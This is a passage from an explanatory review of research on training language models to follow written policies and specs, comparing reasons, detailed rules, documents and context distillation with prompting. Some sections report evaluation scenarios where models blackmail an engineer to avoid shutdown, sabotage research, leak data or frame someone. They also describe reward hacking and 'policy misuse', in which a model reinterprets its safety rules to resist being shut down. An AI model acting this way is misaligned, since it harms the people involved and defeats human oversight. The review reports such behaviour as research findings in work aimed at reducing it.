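The baggage rule has nine branches, one for each combination of tier and cabin. Demonstrations drawn at random may miss some of them, while CAP-CPT's training data includes questions about every branch and thousands of scenarios for the rule. Better coverage probably explains much of its success. With 30,000 demonstrations, Qwen-2.5-32B gained 0.01 from CAP-CPT at depth one and 0.33 at depth three, where rare branches come up more often. But coverage can't explain all of the benefit, since with 1,000 demonstrations both models gained most at depth one.

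The scenario ablation tests this more directly. If the simulated cases taught the rule in a form that the model could adjust, removing them should have hurt performance on override tasks as well as ordinary ones. Instead, agents trained without the scenarios did slightly better on override at four of the five data sizes and equally well at the other, ending at 0.27 against 0.25. Liu and colleagues suggest that these agents were less rigid because they had less training on the policy. The differences are too small to show that scenarios do harm. However, adding more than 100,000 cases made agents better at the calculations they had practised without visibly improving their ability to change those calculations.

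TriMPI offers some evidence that training on a policy's text teaches a model more than training on answers alone. Models trained on ClevrPolicy often cited conditions that weren't in the policy. Wang and colleagues compared how often each condition appeared in a model's reasoning and in correct reasoning. The average gap was 39.7 after SFT and 38.7 after adding GRPO, even though GRPO greatly increased the number of correct answers. With the full TriMPI method, the gap fell to 7.1. Rewarding answers made the model more accurate but barely brought its reasoning closer to the policy, while the stages that used the policy's text improved both accuracy and reasoning.

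Neither study tests whether a model can apply a branch of the policy that it has only read about. To test this, a developer could leave gold members in basic economy out of every scenario and demonstration, but keep the sentence in the policy text that gives them two free bags. An agent that charged those customers correctly would have learned that part of the rule from the text.

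## Does teaching the reasons behind the rules help?

Models trained on the reasons behind their rules, along with examples of following them, often behave better in situations unlike their training data. It is less certain that the reasons cause the improvement, because text that gives reasons tends to differ from other training text in several ways. Detailed rules without reasons also help, and one experiment that gave different reasons for the same rules found little difference.

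Teaching the reason for a rule could help when the rule doesn't cover a case. Suppose an airline's policy gives silver members two free bags and doesn't mention wheelchairs. A model that has learned only the allowance might charge for a wheelchair as a third bag. A model that has also learned that the fee exists to limit how much luggage people choose to bring could infer that it shouldn't apply. The model would still have to learn the rule itself, because it couldn't work out from any reason that the allowance is two bags rather than three.

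Most of the research concerns model specs, which are documents describing how an AI model should behave and why. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its spec a constitution. Model specs leave much more to judgement than a baggage policy does.

### Reasoning about written rules

In December 2024, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) described a way to teach a model the text of its safety rules. Developers had previously used such rules mainly to produce or label training responses, so the model had to work out the rules from the examples. OpenAI's method has five steps:

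1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in the prompt and have the model answer requests, with a chain of thought that refers to the rules.
3. Keep the answers that another model, which can see the rules, scores highly, and delete the rules from the prompts.
4. Train the model on these answers by SFT.
5. Continue with RL, using the scores of the model that can see the rules as part of the reward.

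In one published example, a user sends a coded message asking how to make a payment that the police can't trace. OpenAI's o1 decodes the message, recalls its policy against helping people break the law, and refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1 did much better than GPT-4o on safety tests, and that the training carried over to unfamiliar situations. The comparison doesn't isolate the training's effect, because o1 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o doesn't. The training method also works with any written rules, with or without reasons, so we can learn little from its success about what reasons add.

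### Refusals with fuller explanations

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked more directly at what a model learns from examples of correct behaviour. In their main tests, a model acts as an agent in a fictional organisation and has a chance to pursue its goal unethically. It can blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time.

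The researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of them and kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Every example showed the right action, but the rate of misaligned actions fell only to 15%.

They then added an instruction to the prompt, generated new responses to such scenarios, and removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans. In the new responses, the model discussed its ethics and values more actively, and training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

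Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in a response matter more than the action. But besides changing the reasons, their instruction pushed the model towards openness and deference to humans, which bear directly on blackmail and sabotage. Even without the instruction, the assistant in one of the printed responses explains that it won't commit sabotage because that would compromise its integrity. The printed response written with the instruction covers more obligations, and the assistant also plans to document the problem and object through proper channels. The experiment therefore compares brief explanations with fuller ones that come with somewhat different actions. To test reasons alone, a developer would have to keep the actions the same and add or remove only the explanations.

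### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Training on near copies of a test can improve the score without fixing the underlying problem. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, the security architect of a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act on a larger share of the network without human approval. The assistant won't choose a number, explains why people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals.

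The researchers used Claude to produce the data in six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review the message and improve it.
5. Write a reply, with an instruction in the prompt to follow the constitution.
6. Compare the conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the reply to fit it better.

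Training on 3 million tokens of this advice lowered the rate of misaligned actions to about 1%. Training on the tempting scenarios took about 85 million tokens to reach the same rate. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment. That assessment covers many more kinds of behaviour than the three original tests, so it is better evidence that the training generalised.

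The final rewrite (step 6) was essential. Without it, the rate was 19%, whereas without step 4 it was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Advice about ethical dilemmas was therefore of little use by itself, even though the model that wrote the replies was told to follow the constitution. The rewrite may have added reasons, improved the advice or both, but Kutasov and colleagues don't separate these changes.

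Better writing alone probably doesn't explain these results. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) generated about 18,000 advice conversations and stories from Claude's constitution, and a matching set from a handbook on careful work, which had no moral content. They used each set to train a small add-on for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The constitution add-on reduced misaligned behaviour in most of their tests. Subtracting the handbook add-on's effects from it usually made the improvement larger.

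If the benefit had come from careful, well-written replies, the subtraction should have removed most of it, so the moral content seems to matter. But the handbook contained neither the constitution's rules nor the reasons for them, so the comparison can't show whether the rules or the reasons helped.

Anthropic tested its own models, mostly on three fictional scenarios, with data and tools that outsiders don't have. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other organisations may get different results. In June 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind described its attempt to adapt the methods to Gemini 3 Flash. It trained the model on single-turn conversations, mostly advice, and tested it on four very different tasks. In one, the model plays a therapist while another model plays a client with delusions and tries to get them confirmed. Fine-tuning improved its results on all four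 tasks, though some of the improvements were mild. This supports the claim that such training can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but the team didn't compare replies with and without reasons.

### Learning the constitution from documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. To test whether the format mattered, they turned each document into a conversation in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the documents learned the constitution's content better and made up fewer claims about it than models trained on the conversations. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

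The researchers suggest that pretraining has accustomed models to learning facts from documents, while a chat answer full of unfamiliar facts might teach the model that the assistant makes things up on this topic. They say they don't fully understand the result. It doesn't necessarily conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that questions and answers taught invented news better than paraphrases did. Their questions made the model use the news, whereas Anthropic's conversations only repeated the documents in another form.

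Some of the documents were stories about AI characters who act in line with the constitution. The stories describe the characters' thoughts as well as their actions, so they can show why a character made a choice. Training on a large set of documents with an emphasis on such stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later RL, though that RL also rewarded harmless behaviour and so didn't work against what the model had learned.

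OpenAI had less success with stories and articles about AIs that behave well. It trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of them, and another copy on a similar amount of text about AIs that behave badly. After training in reasoning, both copies did at least as well on chat tests as a model trained on neither set, and the two copies scored about the same on most tests. On a test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the other. OpenAI suggests that the subject of the documents may have mattered more than how the AIs in them behaved. Many of the documents described why an AI had chosen one action over another, so including a character's reasons isn't always enough.

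### Reciting values without acting on them

A model trained on a constitution might learn to recite it without changing its behavior. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by comparing many experimental models trained on different mixtures of documents. The models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and committed blackmail less often. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had absorbed some of the content.

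The correlation is limited evidence that better recall improves behaviour, because the models also differed in how much document training they had received, and more training could have improved each separately. The researchers also found that models answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", a gap that remained in Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that a model can describe what Claude should value without giving the same answer about itself.

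The first models the Google DeepMind team trained on documents could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team worked for many weeks before the documents helped, and its early attempts often damaged the model's other abilities.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable because it helps developers find those flaws. The researchers hoped that the model could then learn to hack without becoming worse in other ways. The model defended the idea even when challenged, but after RL taught it to hack, it scored as more misaligned than hacking models that had not read the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

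The researchers suggest that documents can more easily create a new association than replace an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. A company may face a milder version of this problem if its stated reason for a rule conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining.

### The same cheeses and two different values

In the experiments so far, the models being compared differed in both the examples and the reasons they were trained on. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) kept the examples the same. Its method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on invented documents about its spec. This stage resembles the first stage of CAP-CPT, but the documents also cover the reasons for the rules.

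The researchers first tried teaching the reasons behind preferences about cheese. Their fine-tuning conversations express opinions such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone could hold these opinions because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or just because of their taste in cheese. The conversations fit all three reasons, which is the problem of underdetermination.

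Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different documents and then fine-tuned both on the same conversations:

| | Copy trained on affordability documents | Copy trained on pro-America documents |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given for the cheese preferences | The cheeses are affordable and easy to get | The cheeses are part of American culture |
| Fine-tuning conversations | Cheese preferences | The same cheese preferences |
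| Behaviour on new subjects | More often prefers affordable art, transport and fashion | More often takes pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions |

The documents must have caused the difference, since nothing else differed. But models trained only on the documents showed the values less strongly than models also trained on the cheese conversations. So the cheese conversations strengthened a preference about fashion or politics, and the documents determined which preference it was.

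The documents also had to present the cheese preferences as a result of the value, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. Including both in the same training data was not enough. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that a stated reason affects what a model learns from examples.

Probability theory offers a way to understand the result. Let A be the hypothesis that the cheese preferences come from a liking for affordable things, B the hypothesis that they come from a liking for American things, and D the conversations. By Bayes' rule,

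P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The conversations are equally likely under both hypotheses, so the first ratio on the right is 1. Fine-tuning on them therefore doesn't change the odds, however many there are. If the documents made A 100 times as likely as B before fine-tuning, A is still 100 times as likely afterwards.

An example on which the two values disagree, such as choosing an expensive American car over a cheap foreign one, might be ten times as likely under B as under A. Two such examples would bring the odds from 100 to 1 in favor of A down to even, and a third would make B ten times as likely as A. Neural networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the calculation suggests that a few conflicting examples could undo the effect of many documents.

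### When a few examples conflict with the reason

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found this effect in an invented shipping business. The model assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter meant to share the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest.

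When following the charter later meant passing over the cheapest crew, the model followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. A copy trained instead on documents about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but this fell to 46% when 2% of the fine-tuning examples conflicted with those documents.

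In conversation, the model that had mostly stopped following the charter still described and endorsed it about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change. This matters for real policies because records of past decisions usually contain mistakes and unofficial exceptions. If staff had waived the baggage fee for a few customers who complained loudly, an agent trained on those bookings might learn to do the same while still giving the correct rule and the reason for it.

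### Tests on tempted agents

Li and colleagues also tested their method on more serious behaviour. In these tests, a model manages a company's email and finds out that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking company data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with a single reply, so they looked quite different from the tests.

These are the rates of misaligned actions for two Qwen models:

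| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| SFT on examples with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

The middle row follows the SFT stage of deliberative alignment but omits its RL stage, so it doesn't measure OpenAI's full method. Training on documents first gave better results than the middle row, even when the SFT examples had no chain of thought. This could help developers who check a model's reasoning for bad intentions and don't want to train that reasoning directly.

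The researchers then varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Models that had read the documents did better at every size. Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many examples to do as well without the documents. Qwen3 needed about 60 times as many without reasoning, or 10 times as many with it. These figures come from one training run per setting and don't account for the 41 million tokens of documents.

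With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 took almost no misaligned actions, even without any documents. For this model, the documents reduced the number of examples needed but didn't produce behaviour that examples alone couldn't. A harder test might still reveal a difference, since the model had little room to improve on this one with or without documents.

The spec also closely matched the tests, which tempt a model to protect itself. It covered how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about accepting impermanence. The results show that explanations can carry over from documents and short conversations to an agent with tools, but not that the same spec would prevent kinds of misconduct its writers had not thought of.

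### Reasons compared with more detailed rules

The specs in these tests contained both rules and reasons. To compare the two, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the reasons behind each rule, and a third divided each rule into many subrules. The last two were equally long, and they used the same amount of training data for all three specs.

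Both additions lowered the rate of misaligned actions compared with the bare rules. Detailed rules therefore helped without added reasons, and the experiment doesn't show that reasons are better in general.

Reasons had a clearer advantage against what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. The Decoder gives the example of a model that treats its own deletion as an irreversible action of the kind a rule forbids, and so resists being shut down. These are the rates of policy misuse:

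| Spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

A model taught that the rule against irreversible actions exists to keep people in control can infer that resisting a shutdown defeats the rule's purpose. A subrule stating that shutdowns don't count as irreversible actions would also close this loophole, but it might leave others open. Reasons would do little for a rule about baggage fees, where a list of exact amounts leaves less to interpret. In line with this, The Decoder reports that concrete guidance worked better than a general principle such as behaving like an ethical human.

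In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found much less benefit from teaching reasons. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, including to avoid harm and to be honest. One constitution gave no reason for the rules, another said that the model must follow them because the constitution assigns them, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. When asked to explain a choice, the model trained on the third constitution referred to American interests, so it had learned to state the reason that constitution gave.

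The researchers then used RL to reward answers to harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. All three models learned to give such answers at similar rates. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was only a small weapon. This is much like policy misuse, and the model with the American reason did it about as often as the other two.

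Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Khursheed and colleagues, unlike Li and colleagues, rewarded their models for breaking the rules. They also trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed a small effect. And the reason they gave for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. A reason probably has to bear on the decision to be of much use, and this one has little to do with the people a crime would hurt and gives a model little help in deciding whether a particular weapon is harmful.

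Worked cases are another way to add detail. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared long lists of safety rules with brief principles and a few cases. They trained small open models on about 500 examples of reasoning from one or the other. One kind of attack succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 38.0% of the time after training on the long rules and 30.5% of the time after training on principles and cases. Against another model, the same attack worked about 80% of the time under either method. Models trained on principles and cases were also more helpful with harmless requests. The two methods differed in both the length of the rules and the presence of cases, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

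### Learning when a rule doesn't apply

Examples can teach a model what a rule says to do without teaching it when the rule applies. The Google DeepMind team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so it trained Gemini on conversations in which the model did this. Gemini then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but the training data included too few cases in which asking would have been wrong. Similarly, an agent trained only on examples of customers with excess luggage could learn to charge everyone.

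The team found that mixing in ordinary conversations helped prevent such problems. It also suspects that documents work better when they explain how to balance one trait against another and when not to follow a trait. Its most successful document did this, but the team didn't test a version without those explanations.

A harder test is whether a model can follow a rule it has only read about. Baines and colleagues ran this test with their shipping charter, which has seven clauses. The documents covered all seven, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The models followed those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%.

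Even these gains depended partly on examples, because the documents contained worked cases of the two clauses. When the researchers replaced those cases with the same amount of description, the gains shrank in both models. In a second experiment, they invented a programming language, demonstrated four of its rules in the fine-tuning examples, and covered another four only in the documents. As fine-tuning went on, the models followed the rules covered only in the documents less often.

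These results look worse than Anthropic's, where training on the constitution improved behaviour in situations the constitution doesn't mention. The kind of rule may explain the difference. A model has read a great deal about blackmail and honesty in pretraining, so a short explanation can build on what it already knows. It has no such background for a charter clause that breaks ties by a crew's registry rank. Many business rules are more like the charter's. An agent might work out from the purpose of a baggage fee that it shouldn't charge for a wheelchair, but it would probably still need examples to reliably apply the baggage allowance for gold members in basic economy.

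## Is it better to keep the rules in the prompt, or to train the model to act as if they were there?

Keeping the rules in the prompt is usually better when they are complicated or change often. Training them into the model makes each request cheaper, and when the instructions are short and general, the trained model does about as well as one that has them in its prompt. But an airline can change a rule in the prompt by editing a sentence, while a model trained on the old rule may keep applying it.

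### Two copies of one model

The most direct way to train a model to act as if a text were in its prompt is context distillation. It uses two copies of the same model. One has the policy in its prompt, the other doesn't, and training adjusts the second copy until it responds as the first does. If c is the policy, x a customer's question and y a response, training minimises

KL = Σ p₀(y | x, c) log [p₀(y | x, c) / p(y | x)]

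averaged over many questions, where p₀ is the original model and p is the copy in training.

Take the silver member with two passengers in economy and five bags. Suppose the prompted copy gives "$50" a probability of 95% and "$150" 5%, while the other copy, which has to guess, gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is

0.95 × log(0.95 / 0.20) + 0.05 × log(0.05 / 0.80) = 1.34

It reaches zero when the trained copy also gives 95% and 5%. The trained copy therefore learns the prompted copy's mistakes along with its right answers.

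The developer needs to write only the questions, because the prompted copy supplies the responses. What the trained copy learns depends on those questions:

| Training question | Prompted copy's response | What the trained copy may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Two passengers, five bags: what is the fee? | $50 | The formula, or one stored fee |
| How many free bags does a silver member get? | Two per passenger | A statement of the rule |
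| Does a wheelchair count as a bag? | Whatever it infers from the policy | A judgement on a case the policy omits, right or wrong |

The first row shows that context distillation doesn't solve the problem of underdetermination.

Some methods already described are forms of context distillation. Liu and colleagues trained their retail agents on responses that the same model had written with the policy in its prompt, and OpenAI's deliberative alignment includes a similar step.

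### Whose responses to train on

In the older form of the method, the prompted copy writes the responses and the other copy learns to reproduce them. Researchers call this off-policy training, where "policy" means the model, not a set of rules. One drawback is that the responses can mention the prompted rules, which the other copy doesn't see. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes an agent that explained a step by referring to "the task guidance". A copy trained on such responses learns to cite guidance it doesn't have.

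In the newer, on-policy form, the unprompted copy writes the response, and the prompted copy supplies probabilities for each next token. If the unprompted copy writes "Silver members get one free bag each, so three bags are extra," the prompted copy gives "two" a much higher probability than "one" at that point, and training pushes the unprompted copy toward "two". But once "one" has been written, "three bags are extra" is a sensible continuation, so training has little to correct in the rest of the sentence.

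*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on chemistry questions. Beyond the 512th token of a response, the two copies disagreed 17 times less than near the start. On questions about recent natural disasters, off-policy training reached 78% accuracy with about a fifth as many training tokens as on-policy training, but on-policy training ended with higher accuracy.

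Their own method generates most of the response with the unprompted copy and uses the prompted copy only for tokens on which the two strongly disagree. Its accuracy came within 1.4 points of on-policy training on all three main tasks, with 38% to 69% fewer tokens. In a separate test of forgetting, average scores on six general benchmarks fell by 1.4 points with this method, 4.5 with on-policy training and 6.6 with off-policy training.

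The ranking may change when a developer repeats the process. In *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had web-research agents attempt tasks, turned the attempts into written lessons, trained the lessons into the agents and started again. On-policy training worked well in the first round but broke down over later rounds, while off-policy training was more stable. Lessons stated as general principles also lasted longer than lessons full of details from particular cases, which eventually left the agents worse than before any training. An airline that retrained its agent after every policy revision would also be training in rounds, but on the revised policy each time instead of the agent's own lessons.

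### Results against the prompted model

In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried the on-policy form with two kinds of text. One was a system prompt, or standing instruction, for answering medical questions or recognising harmful content. The other was a list of lessons that a model had written after solving maths problems or playing the grid games Sokoban and Frozen Lake. They also reversed the divergence, so that it penalises the trained copy for giving responses to which the prompted copy assigns low probability.

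These are some of the accuracy scores, in per cent:

| Model and task | Untrained, no text | Untrained, text in prompt | Off-policy, no text | On-policy, no text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful content | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
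| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

The trained copies beat the prompted model they were imitating. Ye and colleagues point out that the trained copies saw extra practice questions. On maths and the games, they also saved a version of each model every two steps and reported the one with the highest test accuracy, an advantage the untrained model didn't have. In the two games, on-policy training beat off-policy training by three or four games out of 128, which could easily be chance. The medical results favour on-policy training more clearly.

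On-policy training also did slightly less damage to performance on other tasks. After learning from Frozen Lake lessons, the model scored 66.7% on IFEval, the instruction-following test, with on-policy training and 65.4% with off-policy training. The original model scored 67.3%. The two methods were within half a point of each other on maths and Sokoban. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model on the harmful-content prompt, its medical accuracy ended about 4 points higher with on-policy training. These tests all cover unrelated tasks, and none measures what happens when the internalised instructions change.

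A later study, *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found less benefit. It built on the same code but averaged the last three saved versions of each model instead of choosing the best. In 12 of its settings, the same model served as both the prompted copy and the trained copy. In ten of these, the trained copy scored below the untrained model with the text in its prompt, though the gap was under three points in nine of the ten. With short instructions, context distillation seems to come close to prompting without reliably beating it.

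### Putting the instructions back

If a model has learned what the original text says, putting that text back in the prompt should do no harm. Wang and colleagues tested this in 14 settings and found that adding the text clearly lowered the trained model's performance in eight. The table shows six settings, including some where the text still helped. The last two columns give results with the researchers' remedy.

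| Model and task | Trained, no text | Trained, text returned | With remedy, no text | With remedy, text returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 74.8 | 65.3 | 74.7 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 77.1 | 75.0 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 58.9 | 63.8 | 62.5 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 51.8 | 40.6 | 51.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Frozen Lake | 63.8 | 52.6 | 69.5 | 65.4 |
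| Qwen3-1.7B with a larger prompted model, Frozen Lake | 73.4 | 86.5 | 74.5 | 70.1 |

Before training, Llama-3.2-3B scored 73.2% on the medical questions with the text in its prompt. Training made it worse at using the text it had learned from. In the TriMPI experiments, too, a model did worse once its tool policy was back in the prompt.

This can happen because the objective compares the trained copy *without* the text to the prompted copy, but does not control how the trained copy responds *with* the text. Both kinds of response depend on the same weights, so training that improves one can disturb the other.

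The remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term to the loss:

loss = distillation loss + β × KL(response without the text ‖ response with the text)

Training treats the response without the text as a fixed target and moves the response with the text towards it. The weight β was 0.5 in most settings, and the extra term requires one more pass through the model per training step. The researchers define harm as the share of correct answers that become wrong when the text returns. The remedy reduced harm in 12 of the 14 settings, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points.

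The harm figures for the games can partly reflect chance, because the model's moves are partly random. On Frozen Lake, Qwen3-4B with the text lost 41.2% of the games it had won without it. But it lost 47.4% of all games with the text, so two attempts at the same game would often end differently anyway. The drop in its overall win rate, from 63.8% to 52.6%, is better evidence of harm. This problem doesn't affect the medical and harmful-content questions, where the models always gave their most likely answer. All the results come from one training run per setting.

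The remedy is risky for a company whose rules change. It trains the model to respond the same way whether or not the policy is in the prompt, which a model could do by ignoring the prompt. If the airline then put a revised policy in the prompt, the agent might keep charging the old fees. The experiments put only the original policy back in the prompt, so they didn't test this. But in the last row of the table, the remedy did remove a benefit the model had been getting from reading the policy.

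### A weight update from a single reading

Context distillation normally requires a new training run for every document. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a separate network to produce the result of that run directly. Such a network, whose output is a set of weights for another network, is called a hypernetwork. It works in four steps:

1. The language model reads the document, and the hypernetwork takes the model's internal activations at every layer.
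2. For each layer, it condenses these activations into eight vectors, however long the document is.
3. It turns the vectors into two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is a small change to that layer's weights.
4. For a long document, it processes each section separately and joins the resulting matrices.

The new weights of a layer are W + αBA, where α sets the size of the change. In the small Gemma model the researchers used, W is a matrix of 2,304 by 9,216, or about 21 million numbers. With eight vectors each, A and B together contain 8 × (2,304 + 9,216) = 92,160 numbers. The hypernetwork learned to produce them from millions of passages, with the same objective as context distillation.

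On short passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the updated model reached about 82% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. The update took under a second, while ordinary context distillation with 100 generated questions took over ten minutes per passage and scored lower. On longer documents, the updated model reached from about 48% to 86% of the score it got with the document in its prompt.

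These tests measure knowledge of facts, not whether an agent follows rules. The instructions for generating training questions also specified mainly fact-seeking ones. ROPES comes closest to testing rules, because its questions require applying background knowledge from a passage to a new situation. The updated model reached 91% of the prompted score on ROPES, but only 66% on DROP, which requires operations such as counting and adding. Working out a baggage fee requires the same sort of calculation.

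Charakorn and colleagues tried one instruction, "You are a useful assistant." They used a hypernetwork to turn it into a weight update, then asked the model SQuAD questions without the passages. The model scored 0.201 with the instruction in the prompt, 0.096 with the update, and 0.211 with ordinary context distillation. They suspect that the hypernetwork had learned to treat every question as being about its input text.

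The later *LatentSkill* (2026) moves closer to policies by generating weight updates from written agent skills, which include instructions. The original method also needs a new hypernetwork for each language model, and training one took about five days on eight H200 processors. *Internalizer* (2026) shares most of the hypernetwork between models to reduce this training time.

### Prompting and internalising compared

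| | Policy in the prompt | Internalised policy | Measured side by side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | The company pays for the text in every request | Training costs more, each request less | Input length, yes; total cost, no |
| Accuracy on complex rules | Falls as conditions nest more deeply | Better or worse, depending on the model and training | Yes, but not for context distillation |
| Changing a rule | Edit the text | Retrain, or add a note that the model may ignore | Only in part |
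| Stating the rule | The model can read it | Poor unless training includes questions about the policy | Yes, for one model and one policy |
| Cases the text omits | The model can reason from the whole text | Depends on the training questions | No |

Whether the shorter input pays for the training depends on the number of requests:

requests needed = training cost / saving per request

Suppose a policy is 50,000 tokens long and a million input tokens cost $1. Removing the policy from the prompt saves five cents per request, so training that costs $5,000 pays for itself after 100,000 requests. With a 1,000-token policy, it would take five million requests. Providers can also store a repeated prompt between calls, as Shin, Ji and colleagues (2024) note in *Generative Prompt Internalization*. If that cut the price of the stored text to a tenth, training would take a million requests to pay for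 itself with the 50,000-token policy. Each revision that requires new training adds to the cost.

In the tests on artificial policies, training worked better on complex rules for the weaker Qwen model, while prompting usually worked better for the stronger one. Complex rules make context distillation harder, because a prompted copy that gets half its requests wrong is a poor example to imitate. Context distillation may also interfere with long reasoning. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models lost the benefit of longer thinking after on-policy training with a prompted copy that could see worked solutions.

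Prompting has its clearest practical advantage when a rule changes, though the override tests of the policy agents had no reliable prompted score for comparison. *Prior-as-Skill* (2026) offers related evidence from models that read sequences of images. The more a model's weights stored about the usual order of events, the less accurate the model became when the images contradicted that order.

A developer could try to prevent this by including changes in the training. The prompted copy would get the full policy and a note that the silver allowance is now one bag, while the copy being trained would get only the note. To match the prompted copy, the trained copy would have to combine the note with the rules in its weights. None of these studies tried this. Hypernetworks are another option. *vSFT* (2026) points out that a developer can keep and edit the text and generate the weights only when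 needed. That would make retraining quick, provided that the weights could carry a complicated rule.

A prompted model is also better at stating its rules, even than the policy agents trained to answer questions about them. Shin and colleagues trained a Llama model to write out its missing prompt, with the reasons for following it, as well as to imitate the prompted copy's responses. This raised its success on computer-operation tasks from 23 to 25 out of 144, which matched the prompted model, and on web browsing from 12 to 14 out of 100, where the prompted model scored 17. The gains are small, and the tasks measure whether the agent acts correctly, not whether it can answer questions about its instructions.

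There is no direct comparison of the two approaches on cases the policy omits, such as the wheelchair. The experiments with model specs didn't compare the trained model with one given the same spec in its prompt. A prompted agent can at least read the whole baggage policy before deciding about the wheelchair. An agent trained by context distillation can copy that decision if a similar question came up in training. Otherwise it has to rely on what it learned from the other questions.
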